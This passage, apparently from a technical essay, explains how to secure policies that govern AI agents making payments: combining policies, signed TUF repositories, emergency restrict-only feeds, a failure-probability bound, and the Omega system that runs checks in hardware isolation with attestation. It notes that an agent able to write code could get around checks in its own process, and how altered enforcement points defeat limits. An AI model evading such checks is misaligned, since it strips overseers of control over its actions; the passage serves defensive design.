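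Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combination of policies *P* and *Q*, written *P* ⊗ *Q*, is always at least as restrictive as each policy alone. They prove this separately for each part of a policy. For example, the tools that both policies allow are a subset of each policy's list, and the smaller budget never exceeds either one. They also prove that any policy that satisfies both *P* and *Q* must be at least as restrictive as *P* ⊗ *Q*, so the combination forbids no more than it has to. The order of combination makes no difference.

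These theorems cover adding a policy but not replacing one. If a thief changes finance's limit from $500 to $50,000, the combined limit rises only to purchasing's $800, provided that the thief cannot change purchasing's policy too. The two departments should therefore have separate TUF repositories with different root keys. TUF does not merge files from different repositories, so the enforcement point would combine the policies itself. The drawback is that a new supplier gets no payments until both departments have added it.

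The same approach can provide a restrict-only feed for urgent changes. Any one of several managers could use their own key to sign a separate file that blocks suppliers or lowers limits, and the enforcement point would combine it with the main policy. A thief with one of these keys could lift other managers' emergency blocks but could not loosen the main policy. The main policy could then keep its threshold of 3 of 5, because the company would rarely need to loosen it in a hurry.

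Tripathi and colleagues assume that the system has already established who is acting and that the facts it uses are correct. They don't claim that the written policy covers everything it should. They separate the causes of failure with an inequality:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

The theorems help only with the last term. If the enforcement point had wrong facts about 1% of the agents' 2,000 daily payments, it might allow up to 20 unsafe payments a day even if it combined the policies perfectly. In Tripathi and colleagues' evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of the events that violated a policy, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks. They partly explain the remaining failures with this inequality, and include misclassified documents and outdated service descriptions among the possible causes.

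The algebra also needs rules that a program can compare, so it cannot combine two system prompts written in ordinary prose.

### Unwise rules and altered enforcement points

TUF would have delivered Compound's faulty Proposal 62 without a failed check. Samuel and colleagues assume that an organisation's internal procedures are secure, and leave them outside the design. TUF can prove that enough of the right people signed a rule, but not that they understood it or that it was a good idea. A company that adopts TUF therefore still needs staged release, readable comparisons and built-in ceilings.

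The design also relies on the receiving program not having been tampered with. If someone alters the enforcement point so that it ignores the $500 limit, it can fetch and verify every policy correctly and still allow a payment of $50,000. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that checks inside the agent's own process are especially exposed, since an agent that can write code could use that ability to get around them.

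Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, address this with a system called Omega, which relies on features of modern processors. Omega runs the policy checks at a higher hardware privilege level than the agents, so an agent cannot change the checker's memory. Through a process called attestation, the hardware also produces a signed report containing hashes of the running software. Before the company lets the agents make payments, it can compare these hashes with those of the version it approved.

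Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine and isolates them from each other, because starting a separate machine for each agent took about 18 seconds. It also keeps a tamper-evident log that links each action to the policy in force.

Omega assumes that the processor works correctly, and it does not defend against physical attacks. It also assumes that a component behaves as expected if its hash matches. If the approved enforcement point has a bug, such as accepting a signature of zeros, attestation will confirm that the buggy version is running.
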